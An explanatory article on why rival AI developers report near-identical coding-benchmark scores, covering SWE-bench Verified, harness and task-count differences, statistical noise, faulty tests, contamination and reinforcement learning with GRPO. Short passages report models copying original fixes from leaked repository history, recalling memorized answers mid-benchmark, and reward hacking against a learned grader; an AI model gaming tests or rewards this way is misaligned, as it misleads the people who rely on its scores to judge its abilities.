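# Why several AI developers reach similar coding-benchmark scores within days of each other

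## The near-equal scores and what a coding benchmark measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them. AI developers, the companies and institutes that train AI models, publish benchmark scores with almost every release. Since 2025, competing developers have repeatedly released models within days of one another and reported scores on the same coding benchmark that differ by a few points or less. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025 with a score of 74.5% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, according to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025). Two days later OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 74.9% on the same benchmark, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025).

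On a benchmark of 500 tasks, a gap of 0.4 percentage points equals two tasks. One explanation is that the rival developers had made the same advances at about the same time, so their models could all reason step by step, use software tools and recover from their own errors. Judging that explanation requires some idea of what a model must do to complete a task and who scores the results.

### What a SWE-bench Verified task contains

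Each task starts from a real issue, usually a bug report, in one of twelve open-source software projects written in Python. The benchmark's builders collected these issues along with the fixes that the projects' maintainers had accepted. Three software developers, from a group of 93, then checked each task for vague descriptions and unfair tests, according to *SWE-bench Verified* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. OpenAI published the remaining 500 tasks in August 2024.

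*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) analyzes the benchmark's tasks. A model receives the text of an issue and the project's code from before the fix, but not the human solution or the tests used to score it. It has to find the fault in the project's files and write a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The evaluation software applies the patch and runs two groups of tests from the project's own test suite. The "Fail-to-Pass" tests failed because of the bug and should now pass. The "Pass-to-Pass" tests passed before and should still pass, which catches patches that break something else. A task counts as solved only if all tests in both groups pass, and the score is the percentage of tasks solved.

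Most of the tasks are small. The annotators judged that an experienced engineer who knew the code would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of them and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. They estimated more than four hours for only three of the 500 tasks. In the quickest group, the human fixes changed five lines of code on average. These estimates may be optimistic. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had engineers fix four of the bugs rated under 15 minutes, and they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, though four bugs are too few to correct the whole scale. The tasks also come from a narrow range of software. Nearly half come from one project, the web framework Django, and over 80% come from the five largest projects.

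A score of 75% therefore means that a model repaired about three quarters of a set of small, clearly described faults in well-known Python code. It is weak evidence of how well the model can design a new feature, work from a muddled request or handle long tasks, which are rare in the benchmark. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a leaderboard from a company that tests models independently, breaks the results down by estimated difficulty. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 both solved 88% of the tasks estimated to take under 15 minutes. On the 42 tasks in the one-to-four-hour band, they solved 43% and 40% respectively. A model that went from 40% to 80% on those 42 tasks would be a much better engineer's assistant, but its overall score would rise by only 3.4 points.

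### The model, the harness and the count

The model is a trained neural network that takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or run a test on its own. The harness, sometimes called a scaffold, is the software that gives the model tools, runs its commands and returns the output. In the simple version that Epoch AI uses, the model writes some reasoning and one action, such as a search through the project's files. The harness carries out the action and shows the model the result. This repeats until the model submits its patch or uses up its budget. Epoch AI cuts off network access and deletes the project's later history because it contains the human solution.

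Developers test their models with harnesses they build themselves or choose from existing ones. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.1 two tools, a command line and a file editor. OpenAI gave GPT-5 a short prompt that stressed verifying solutions thoroughly, and noted that the same prompt did not help its older model o3. A published score therefore measures the model and harness together. Brand and Denain estimate that a good harness can raise performance by up to 20%.

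Even the number of tasks varies. Anthropic scored Claude Opus 4.1 on all 500 tasks. OpenAI left out 23 that did not run reliably on its computers and scored GPT-5 on the remaining 477. GPT-5's score on the full set would have been about 71.5% if it had failed all 23 and about 76% if it had solved them all. Neither extreme is likely, but the range is far wider than the 0.4 points between the two models' reported scores.

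Public scores come mostly from developers' launch announcements, where comparison tables often combine figures from different sources. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, traced the figures in four launches from the first days of September 2026. Google and Meta both stated that they copied rivals' scores from public leaderboards or from the rivals' own disclosures. Whole runs of numbers from Anthropic's table appeared unchanged in OpenAI's. Copying a published score is reasonable if the test conditions match, but they often don't. On the AutomationBench benchmark, Anthropic reported 26.9% for its model Claude Opus 5, while Meta reported 50.3% for the same model.

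Independent testers avoid part of this problem by running every model through the same harness. Vals AI uses a minimal one whose only tool is a command line. This makes scores easier to compare, although a developer can fairly object that its model would do better with tools it was trained to use. GPT-5 scored 74.9% in OpenAI's own test and 69.0% in Vals AI's.

### The clusters, with dates

The pattern of August 2025 recurred in November. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, and *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025) reported a score of 76.2% on SWE-bench Verified. The next day OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (OpenAI, 2025) reported 77.9%. That score came from a new "extra high" setting, which lets the model reason for longer. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, pointed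 out on his weblog that the model scored 76.5% at the "high" setting. He also calculated that the 77.9% score was 0.7 of a percentage point, or three to four tasks, above that of the previous leader, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Anthropic followed with Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November (Trilogy AI, *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.5*, 2025). Anthropic reported a score of 80.9%, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Rolls Out Claude Opus 4.5* (2025). That is 4.7 points above Gemini 3 Pro, a meaningful gap by the standards of these tables, but both models score 76.4% on Vals AI's harness.

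On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex within half an hour of each other, closer than any other pair here. Their scores still differed widely on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer through a command line. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 65% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3%. *Claude Opus 4.6 pushes the envelope* (2026), an issue of DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, printed Anthropic's claim to the highest score on that benchmark directly above the item with OpenAI's higher one. On SWE-bench Verified, however, the two models scored 78.2% and 78.0% when Vals AI ran both.

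Whatever produces the near-ties does not affect every coding test equally, and the same pair of models can score close together on one test and far apart on another. This was already visible in November, when Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* compared Gemini 3 Pro with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. On SWE-bench Verified, they scored 76.2%, 77.2% and 76.3% respectively, all within one point of each other. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, they scored 54.2%, 42.8% and 47.6%, a spread of more than eleven points.

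In the summer of 2026, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI all scored 34.7% on Senior SWE-Bench, a benchmark from the company Snorkel that grades the quality of the code as well as whether it works. Ehrenberg (2026), who reported the tie in *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion*, called it a coincidence. Each model solved 33 tasks, but only 13 tasks were solved by all three, and together the models solved 55 different tasks. When Ehrenberg counted only whether the code passed its tests, Claude Opus 5 was clearly ahead.

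In September, four developers released models in a single week. DeepSWE, another test of coding agents, is the benchmark on which all four can be compared. Three of the launch scores are within 1.7 points of each other, and Claude Fable 5.1 trails by more than six points. Marie warns that the four scores did not come from one controlled experiment.

| When | Benchmark and tester | Models and scores | Spread (points) |
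|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, each developer | Claude Opus 4.1 (5 Aug) 74.5%; GPT-5 (7 Aug) 74.9% | 0.4 |
| November 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, each developer | Gemini 3 Pro (18 Nov) 76.2%; GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (19 Nov) 77.9%; Claude Opus 4.5 (24 Nov) 80.9% | 4.7 |
| February 2026 | SWE-bench Verified, Vals AI | Claude Opus 4.6 (5 Feb) 78.2%; GPT-5.3-Codex (5 Feb) 78.0%; Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Feb) 78.8% | 0.8 |
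| February 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.0, each developer | Claude Opus 4.6 (5 Feb) about 65%; GPT-5.3-Codex (5 Feb) 77.3% | about 12 |
| July 2026 (date of the leaderboard, not of the releases) | Senior SWE-Bench, Snorkel | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each 34.7% | 0 |
| August 2026 | SWE-bench Verified, Vals AI | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 96.4%; Grok 4.6 95.6%; Gemini 3.7 Flash (13 Aug) 80.8% | 15.6 |
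| September 2026 | DeepSWE, launch figures | Claude Fable 5.1 67.4%; Gemini 3.8 Flash (2 Sept) 73.7%; Muse Spark 1.3 75.4%; GPT-6 Astra (3 Sept) 74.1% | 8.0 |

Comparing Gemini 3.7 Flash with the other two models in the August 2026 row may be unfair, because it belongs to Google's cheaper line. Still, it came out in the same month as they did and scored about fifteen points lower.

The table omits one well-known near-tie because both systems ran Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. In July 2026, the two systems stood at 53.4% and 53.5% on FrontierCode 1.1, which measures whether a patch is good enough for a project's maintainers to accept. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the main score covers the 100 hardest tasks, averages five runs of each, and takes each model at its best reasoning setting. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* presents Opus 5 as coming close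 to Fable 5 at half the price. Anthropic designed the cheaper model to nearly match the more expensive one, which explains a gap that would be striking between competitors.

### The shared-advances explanation and its rivals

After the September releases, the newsletter AI Central described the labs' progress as parallel. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash had both improved most in coding and autonomous work, a common target that, according to the newsletter, "two competing labs reached independently and nearly simultaneously." The newsletter infers this from the launch dates and from where the scores rose. It offers no evidence about what happened inside either company, so "independently" is an assumption.

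In its announcement, OpenAI credited GPT-5 with deeper reasoning, more reliable tool use and better handling of tool errors. Hassabis and his co-authors announced Gemini 3 in similar terms, describing agents that plan software, write it and check their own code. OpenAI stressed that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max keeps revising its work and fixing failed tests until it succeeds, in some internal trials for more than 24 hours. The usual explanation for these shared advances is reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to the rewarded attempts. Programming suits this method well because a test suite can determine the reward automatically.

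These accounts do resemble each other, but they are sales documents, and none of them gives a measurement of how many points each advance was worth. The test setups also differed. Anthropic obtained the 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1 without "extended thinking", the mode in which the model reasons at length before it acts, and without a planning tool that an earlier model had used. GPT-5 did use reasoning to reach nearly the same score. Two developers can evidently get similar scores with somewhat different methods, at least in how they run the test.

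It helps to separate three questions that the phrase "similar scores within days" runs together.

- **Why are the scores close?** The Senior SWE-Bench tie shows that this can happen without a shared release week.
- **Why are the dates close?** On 5 February 2026 they were as close as they could reasonably be, and on Terminal-Bench 2.0 the scores were twelve points apart.
- **Why do competing developers' scores rise together?** On Vals AI's harness the best models stood at about 76% in November 2025. By 1 September 2026, seven models from five developers had reached between 95% and 97%.

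The third question is how closely other developers follow the frontier, the best performance that any released model has reached at a given date. SWE-bench Verified is no longer useful for answering it. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because the top scores have almost no room left to rise, and Epoch AI labels it "Flawed". Comparisons over longer periods need a measure like the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that Epoch AI estimates from results on many benchmarks.

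Shared advances would most directly explain why the scores rise together. If every developer learns to train models that use tools well, every developer's score should go up. But that doesn't mean the scores should go up by the same amount, and shared advances don't explain why two companies chose the same week, let alone the same half hour.

Three rival explanations try to fill those gaps:

- Measurement limits: chance variation, a ceiling on the score, faulty tests and leaked answers can push models of different ability towards the same number.
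- Shared inputs: developers draw on the same published methods, similar data, a common pool of staff and similar computing hardware, and so they advance at a similar pace whether or not they hit on the same ideas.
- Competition: developers work towards the benchmarks on which rivals advertise and time their launches with rivals in view, which is how The Decoder's *Anthropic prepares for GPT-5 by releasing its upgraded Claude Opus 4.1 model* read the first pair in the table.

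## How chance, ceilings and leaked answers bring scores together

A benchmark score is an estimate. A model that solves 80% of one set of 500 tasks would solve a slightly different share of another 500 similar tasks, and its score on the original 500 would also change on a second run. A gap between two models is evidence that one is better only if it is larger than these variations.

### Sampling error

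The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. For a score p on n tasks that the model either solves or fails, it is √(p(1−p)/n). A score of 80% on 500 tasks has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. About 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, so a reported 80% is consistent with a true rate between about 76.5% and 83.5%.

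The gap between two independent scores is less certain than either score, because both contribute error. If each score has a standard error of 1.8 points, the gap has a standard error of 1.8 × √2, or about 2.5 points, so two scores must differ by about 5 points to be distinguishable at the usual 95% level. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 differed by only 0.4 points in August 2025.

Rival models attempt the same tasks, however, so comparing them task by task is more precise. Only the tasks that one model solves and the other fails help show which is better. If two equally good models disagree on 10% of the 500 tasks, each should win about half of those 50, and the difference in wins has a standard error of √50, or about 7 tasks. A lead of 14 tasks (32 wins against 18), or 2.8 percentage points, is then enough to tell them apart. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended that developers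 publish these question-level differences and their standard errors. Launch tables mostly give only percentages, so readers can apply only the five-point threshold.

Even five points may be too few. The formula treats the tasks as independent, but nearly half of them come from Django, so a model that knows Django's code unusually well would gain on many of them at once. Repeated attempts create a similar problem, because five runs of the same 500 tasks don't give 2,500 independent results. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, standard errors can more than triple when the analysis accounts for repeated attempts at the same task.

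### Variation between runs

Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same model can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the effect on SWE-bench Verified. They tested three open models with two harnesses and two randomness settings, running each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 tasks. The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs was 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a run from the average, was 0.7 to 1.8 points. One of the strongest combinations, which used Mistral's Devstral-2, averaged 63.5% and ranged from 61.8% to 65.0%.

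Setting the randomness to zero did not remove the variation, because the computing still produces small numerical differences. On one Django task, two such runs produced identical reasoning for the first 93 tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes). One run then searched a single file for the relevant code, put its patch in the wrong place and failed. The other searched a whole directory and succeeded. Bjarnason and his colleagues calculate that, with a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, a tester needs 9 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference, and 36 runs for a 1-point difference.

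A model's total score can stay steady from run to run while the tasks it solves change a great deal. In *SWE-agent* (2024), six runs of GPT-4 on a smaller version of SWE-bench scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, but the model solved 32.7% of the tasks in at least one run.

Newer models' scores also vary between runs. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents keep changing a web application over ten requests, ran its tests three times. The grades of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 each varied by about 0.025 between runs, while the gap between the two models was 0.001. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation, but a gap that small is plainly not enough to show which model is better.

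Published scores do not seem to come mainly from lucky runs. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) at Amazon's cloud division ran each model five times with one basic harness. Developers had published SWE-bench Verified scores for 17 of the models in the main comparison. Fourteen of those scores fell inside the 95% interval around the team's result for the same model, two fell below it and one above.

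Random error makes a small gap between two scores impossible to interpret, but it cannot produce a series of near-ties by itself, because on average it pushes scores apart. Two equally good models that disagree on 10% of the tasks would typically score about 1.1 points apart. Two models with a true gap of 5 points would score within one point of each other only about one time in twenty, even if their errors were independent.

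### Compression near the top of the scale

A limit on the scale can bring scores together. Test designers often describe the chance of solving a task with a logistic curve, p = 1/(1 + e^−(a−d)), where a is the model's ability and d is the task's difficulty, both measured in logits. An advantage of 0.5 logits always multiplies the odds of success by 1.65, but its effect on the score depends heavily on where the model starts.

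| Weaker model's score | Score with 0.5 logits more ability | Gap (points) | Standard error on 500 tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62.2% | 12.2 | 2.2 |
| 80% | 86.8% | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 93.7% | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| 95% | 96.9% | 1.9 | 1.0 |

The standard error also shrinks near the top, but more slowly than the gap between scores, so the same difference in ability is harder to detect at 95% than at 50%.

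The curve treats all tasks as equally hard, but most SWE-bench Verified tasks are easy, so scores move closer together well before the overall score reaches 90%. By November 2025 the best models had little room to outscore each other on the quickest tasks.

### Tests that reject correct fixes

Faulty tests could lower the highest score a model can reach. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's investigation into whether the models or the benchmark had caused the slowdown. OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 independent runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem the engineers reported.

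They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of tasks, the tests required details that the issue never mentioned. One task from the project pylint, for example, could be passed only with a function called `get_annotation`, a name not given in the description. In 18.8%, the tests covered functions that the description left out. A task from the mathematics library SymPy described one bug, but its tests came from a fix for three. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

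That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500. A model that solved every sound task and failed all 82 would score 83.6%. If that were the maximum, models that scored 78% in February 2026 had already solved 93% of the solvable tasks. An advantage of 0.5 logits would then have raised a score by only about 2 points, too few to detect in a single test run, instead of about 7.

Models can still score above 83.6%. OpenAI called the faulty tasks "extremely difficult or impossible", but a model can pass one by guessing the required name, following the project's habits closely, or remembering the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In April 2026, Anthropic reported an average of 93.9% over five runs for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected partners. To reach that average, the model must have passed more than 50 of the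 82 faulty tasks, even if it solved all 418 others. In the LessWrong discussion *Claude Mythos system card preview*, one commenter had believed that scores would level off well below 100% and had not been sure that 93.9% was possible.

Brand and Denain had estimated a lower error rate in June 2025. They took the five best systems on the public leaderboard and found 85 tasks that none of them had solved. They inspected 40 of these and judged 14 invalid. Applying that proportion to all 85 tasks gave an error rate of 6% for the whole benchmark, and including tasks that only one or two systems had solved raised it to 10%. OpenAI looked at a larger group of tasks and still found a higher share of faults, so the two teams probably disagreed about what makes a test unfair.

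A small check by METR points towards the lower estimate. Maintainers of three of the projects reviewed AI-written fixes that had failed the tests and would have accepted the fix for only one of 27 issues. With so few cases, the true rate could be as high as 19%. Maintainers also turn down working code for poor style, so a fix can be correct by OpenAI's standard and still be rejected in METR's check.

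### Answers in the training data

Contamination means that a benchmark's problems or solutions are in a model's training data. SWE-bench Verified is highly vulnerable to it because its projects are public and half its issues date from 2020 or earlier. OpenAI tested its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview for contamination. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the original fix and the tests, then questioned the model being tested for up to 15 turns to elicit anything it had memorized.

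All three could recall some of the answers. GPT-5.2 reproduced an original fix after seeing a short piece of the issue. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function changed by another fix and quoted a code comment verbatim. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of an issue and its fix when given only the task's ID number. Models can also use such knowledge during the benchmark itself. While working on a Django task whose tests required a parameter that the task description didn't mention, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added the parameter around version 4.1. But OpenAI published only examples, not how often each model recalled answers, so its test does not show how many points each one gained.

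Shared contamination narrows gaps slightly. Suppose two models would score 80% and 70% without leaked answers, and both can pass the same random fifth of the tasks from memory. Their scores rise to 84% and 76%, and the gap falls from 10 points to 8. If one model has memorized more answers than the other, contamination can just as easily widen the gap.

To screen its own results for memorization, Anthropic used a Claude model to compare every patch with the original fix and estimate the probability that the tested model had copied it. Anthropic then removed every task on which any attempt by any of the compared models looked suspicious and recalculated the scores. At its reference setting, which removed 8–15% of the tasks on three versions of SWE-bench, Claude Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. Its lead on the full set of SWE-bench Verified tasks was 13.1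 points.

Anthropic concluded that memorization did not explain the improvement, but acknowledged that the new model may have memorized some of the harder tasks. Anthropic was checking its own model, and the check looks for copied text, so it could miss a model that remembered only the name a test required and wrote the rest of the code itself. *How good is Mythos?*, an independent analysis, put the model a month or two ahead of the trend on many high-quality benchmarks and about three months ahead on SWE-bench Pro, though memorization may have inflated the SWE-bench Pro result.

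### The replacement benchmark

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. Within eight months the best score on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (OpenAI, July 2026) reports the results. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, and AI agents supervised by a researcher found that 200 of them were broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each suspicious task and found 249 broken ones, or 34.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. A separate audit on LessWrong, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable as written.

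As with the older benchmark, the best models had passed many tasks that the reviewers considered broken. A score of 80.3% means 587 solved tasks, but only 482 of the 731 were sound by the engineers' count, so at least 105 of the solved tasks were faulty. This is partly because some of the faults raise scores. The engineers judged that the tests for 9.4% of the benchmark checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

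SWE-bench Pro also leaked answers during the test itself, because its public test environments contained the projects' later history, including the original fixes. Gupta and colleagues found that this inflated the scores of affected models by up to 6.9%. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from that history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

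### What a passing test leaves out

A pass-or-fail test can also hide differences by giving good and mediocre fixes the same mark. In a study published in March 2026, METR had four maintainers from the projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review 296 fixes written by five AI models from 2024 and 2025. Of these fixes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that their projects had already accepted, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each fix. They approved only 68% of the human fixes, which shows how much such judgements vary, and METR scaled the models' results to that baseline.

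After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still about 24 points below the automated score. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests, for reasons ranging from poor style to failure to solve the reported problem. METR does not treat this as a fixed limit on what the models can do, because each model had one attempt and no feedback.

In the study, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 contributed similar numbers of fixes that passed the tests (60, 61 and 63). The maintainers did not consider the work equal, however, and METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

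### Which scores developers publish

Developers choose which results to announce. Gupta and colleagues compared their own measurements with published ones for 21 models. Developers had published a score for 17 of the models on SWE-bench Verified, for 15 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and for only 11 on SWE-bench Pro.

Developers can give good reasons for omitting a score. Anthropic left MMMU-Pro, a test with questions about images, out of its report on Claude Mythos Preview because it had found many of the images in its training data. The same report has no SWE-bench Verified score for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 because OpenAI no longer published one. It also leaves Gemini 3.1 Pro out of its results on a modified version of Terminal-Bench because Anthropic could not reproduce the model's earlier results.

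Leaving out results can make the field look more even than it is. A developer whose model trails by ten points on a benchmark can omit that benchmark, so the remaining comparisons are mostly wins and near-ties. Commentators also choose which results to cover, and a gap of 0.2 points makes a better story than one of 12. It is not known how many unfavourable results developers hold back, so there is no reliable estimate of this effect in points.

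### How much of each cluster these effects explain

The last column below gives the smallest gap between two independent scores that is statistically significant at the 95% level. This gap is much larger for benchmarks with few tasks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, DeepSWE has 113, and the tied scores on Senior SWE-Bench imply that it has 95.

| Cluster | Observed gap (points) | Gap needed (points) |
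|---|---|---|
| August 2025, SWE-bench Verified | 0.4 | 5.5 |
| November 2025, SWE-bench Verified, highest and lowest | 4.7 | 5.1 |
| February 2026, SWE-bench Verified, highest and lowest | 0.8 | 5.1 |
| February 2026, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | about 12 | 13.2 |
| July 2026, Senior SWE-Bench | 0 | 13.5 |
| August 2026, SWE-bench Verified, top two | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| September 2026, DeepSWE, highest and lowest | 8.0 | 11.7 |

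None of these gaps passes the test, including the large one on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Task-by-task results might well reveal differences within some of the pairs. Without them, the scores cannot show whether the models in a cluster differ.

Chance is enough to explain why the gap in August 2025 was 0.4 points and not 3 or 4, but not why both models scored near 75%. METR puts the best models of early 2025 at 40–52% on the same benchmark, so two developers that finished within five points of each other that August had stayed close while scores rose quickly. A ceiling did not cause the exact tie on Senior SWE-Bench, since both models scored only 34.7%. They could have tied even if their true abilities on such tasks differ by several points.

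Compression matters most in February 2026. The Terminal-Bench gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex corresponds to about 0.6 logits. If neither model could solve the faulty tasks, the same advantage would have added only about 2 points on SWE-bench Verified, well within the error. Two months later Claude Mythos Preview scored 13 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6, so a much stronger model could still get a clearly higher score. Even in August 2026, when the benchmark could no longer rank the top models, it could still distinguish them from Gemini 3.7 Flash.

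These effects explain much less about how all the developers reached such high scores. In late 2023 the best models solved under 5% of the tasks in the original SWE-bench, and by November 2025 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%. Part of the rise came from removing unfair tasks. OpenAI's reviewers examined 1,699 of the original tasks and kept 500. Even if the early models could solve 5% of the 1,699 tasks and all 85 of those were kept, they would have scored only 17% on the new set.

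The remaining rise of more than 60 points is over thirty times the standard error. Ceilings and over-strict tests lower scores, so they would have made progress look slower. Contamination can raise scores, but most of these projects' fixes were already public when the early models failed, and Anthropic's screening removed only a few points from a much larger lead. METR's maintainers also accepted more fixes from newer models, although their acceptance rate may have risen about 10 points a year more slowly than the automated score. The climb from about 80% to 96% is harder to interpret, because it includes dozens of tasks that a model is unlikely to pass unless it guesses or remembers what the tests require.

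## Training models to reason step by step

The best scores rose by more than 60 points in about two years, which measurement effects cannot explain, so developers must have improved how they build their models. One change in this period was that all the leading developers trained reasoning models, which learn to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Older models could also write out steps when asked, and doing so often improved their answers. Reasoning models go further because their training rewards chains of thought that end in a correct result.

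### How the training works

The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A developer collects problems whose answers a program can check, and the model makes several attempts at each one. The program gives every attempt a reward, typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training software then adjusts the model to make the text of successful attempts more probable and that of failed attempts less probable. The adjusted model then attempts the next batch of problems.

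A reward of 1 means little on an easy problem, where nearly every attempt earns it, so the training compares attempts at the same problem with each other. The Chinese developer DeepSeek does this with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which its researchers describe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Each attempt gets an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

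A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Suppose a model makes eight attempts to fix a bug and two of them pass the tests. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. Two rewards are 0.75 above the mean and six are 0.25 below it, so the variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8 = 0.1875 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero.

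This example divides by eight to get the variance, the convention in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), a paper on a variant of GRPO. Dividing by seven, as statisticians often do for samples, would give +1.62 and −0.54. The number of successes matters much more:

| Attempts that pass, out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
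| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

Training strongly reinforces a rare success, but the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) identifies this as a weakness of GRPO on hard problems, where most attempts earn 0. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation also produces the largest individual advantages on problems that the model almost always solves or almost always fails. Developers therefore have to choose their problems carefully, and a problem that is useful for one model may be too hard or too easy for another.

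The software applies an attempt's advantage to every token in it. A pointless step in a successful attempt is therefore reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem, and useful steps are reinforced more than pointless ones only over many attempts. Two safeguards keep the model from changing too fast. Clipping limits how much changing the probability of any one attempt can improve the training objective, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting far from a reference copy of itself.

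DeepSeek tested the method on DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that received no worked examples of reasoning before reinforcement learning began. The model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per training step, or about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer, and it increasingly checked its results and tried other approaches. However, DeepSeek acknowledges that the underlying model had already been trained on a large amount of mathematical reasoning and code, which let it produce plausible attempts for the reinforcement learning to select from.

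### Why programming suits the method

A developer can automatically score millions of attempts at a coding problem by running tests on each program. Essays have no comparable check. A developer can train a second model to grade them, but DeepSeek found that a model in a long training run learns to exploit such a grader, a problem called reward hacking. For mathematics, coding and logic, DeepSeek used only fixed rules to decide the reward.

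Programming contest websites often keep their tests private, so DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, both had models write new ones. *Kimi k1.5* (2025) describes Moonshot's procedure. A model generated 50 test cases for each problem, and the researchers ran ten known correct solutions on them. They accepted a test case if at least seven solutions gave matching results, and kept the problem if at least nine solutions passed all the accepted tests. Of 1,000 sampled contest problems, they added 323 to the training set. DeepSeek also used correct human solutions to remove faulty tests, then selected tests that caught incorrect solutions.

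DeepSeek's training data also included about 8,000 bug-fixing problems. Each had a real issue from the code-sharing site GitHub, the faulty code and a set of tests, which is essentially the format of a SWE-bench Verified task. But evaluating a fix to a real project takes a long time and slows training, which DeepSeek's researchers gave as the reason they had not used reinforcement learning extensively on software engineering.

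### The spread from OpenAI to its rivals

OpenAI released the first of these models, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. Its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reported that reinforcement learning had taught the model to use its chain of thought, and that accuracy rose both with more training and with more time to reason on each question. The announcement did not describe the algorithm, and OpenAI hid the model's raw chains of thought from users, partly for competitive reasons. Rivals therefore knew that the approach worked and roughly what it involved, but had to work out the details themselves.

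Six other developers released reasoning models within the next six months:

| Date | Developer | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI | o1-preview |
| November 2024 | Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview |
| December 2024 | Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 |
| 20 January 2025 | Moonshot AI | Kimi k1.5 |
| February 2025 | xAI | Grok 3 (beta) |
| February 2025 | Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |

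The exact order depends on what counts as a release. *Beyond Model Scaling* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot had shown preliminary reasoning models in November 2024, while Alibaba's full QwQ-32B came out in March 2025. By any reasonable definition, OpenAI led the next developer by a few months at most.

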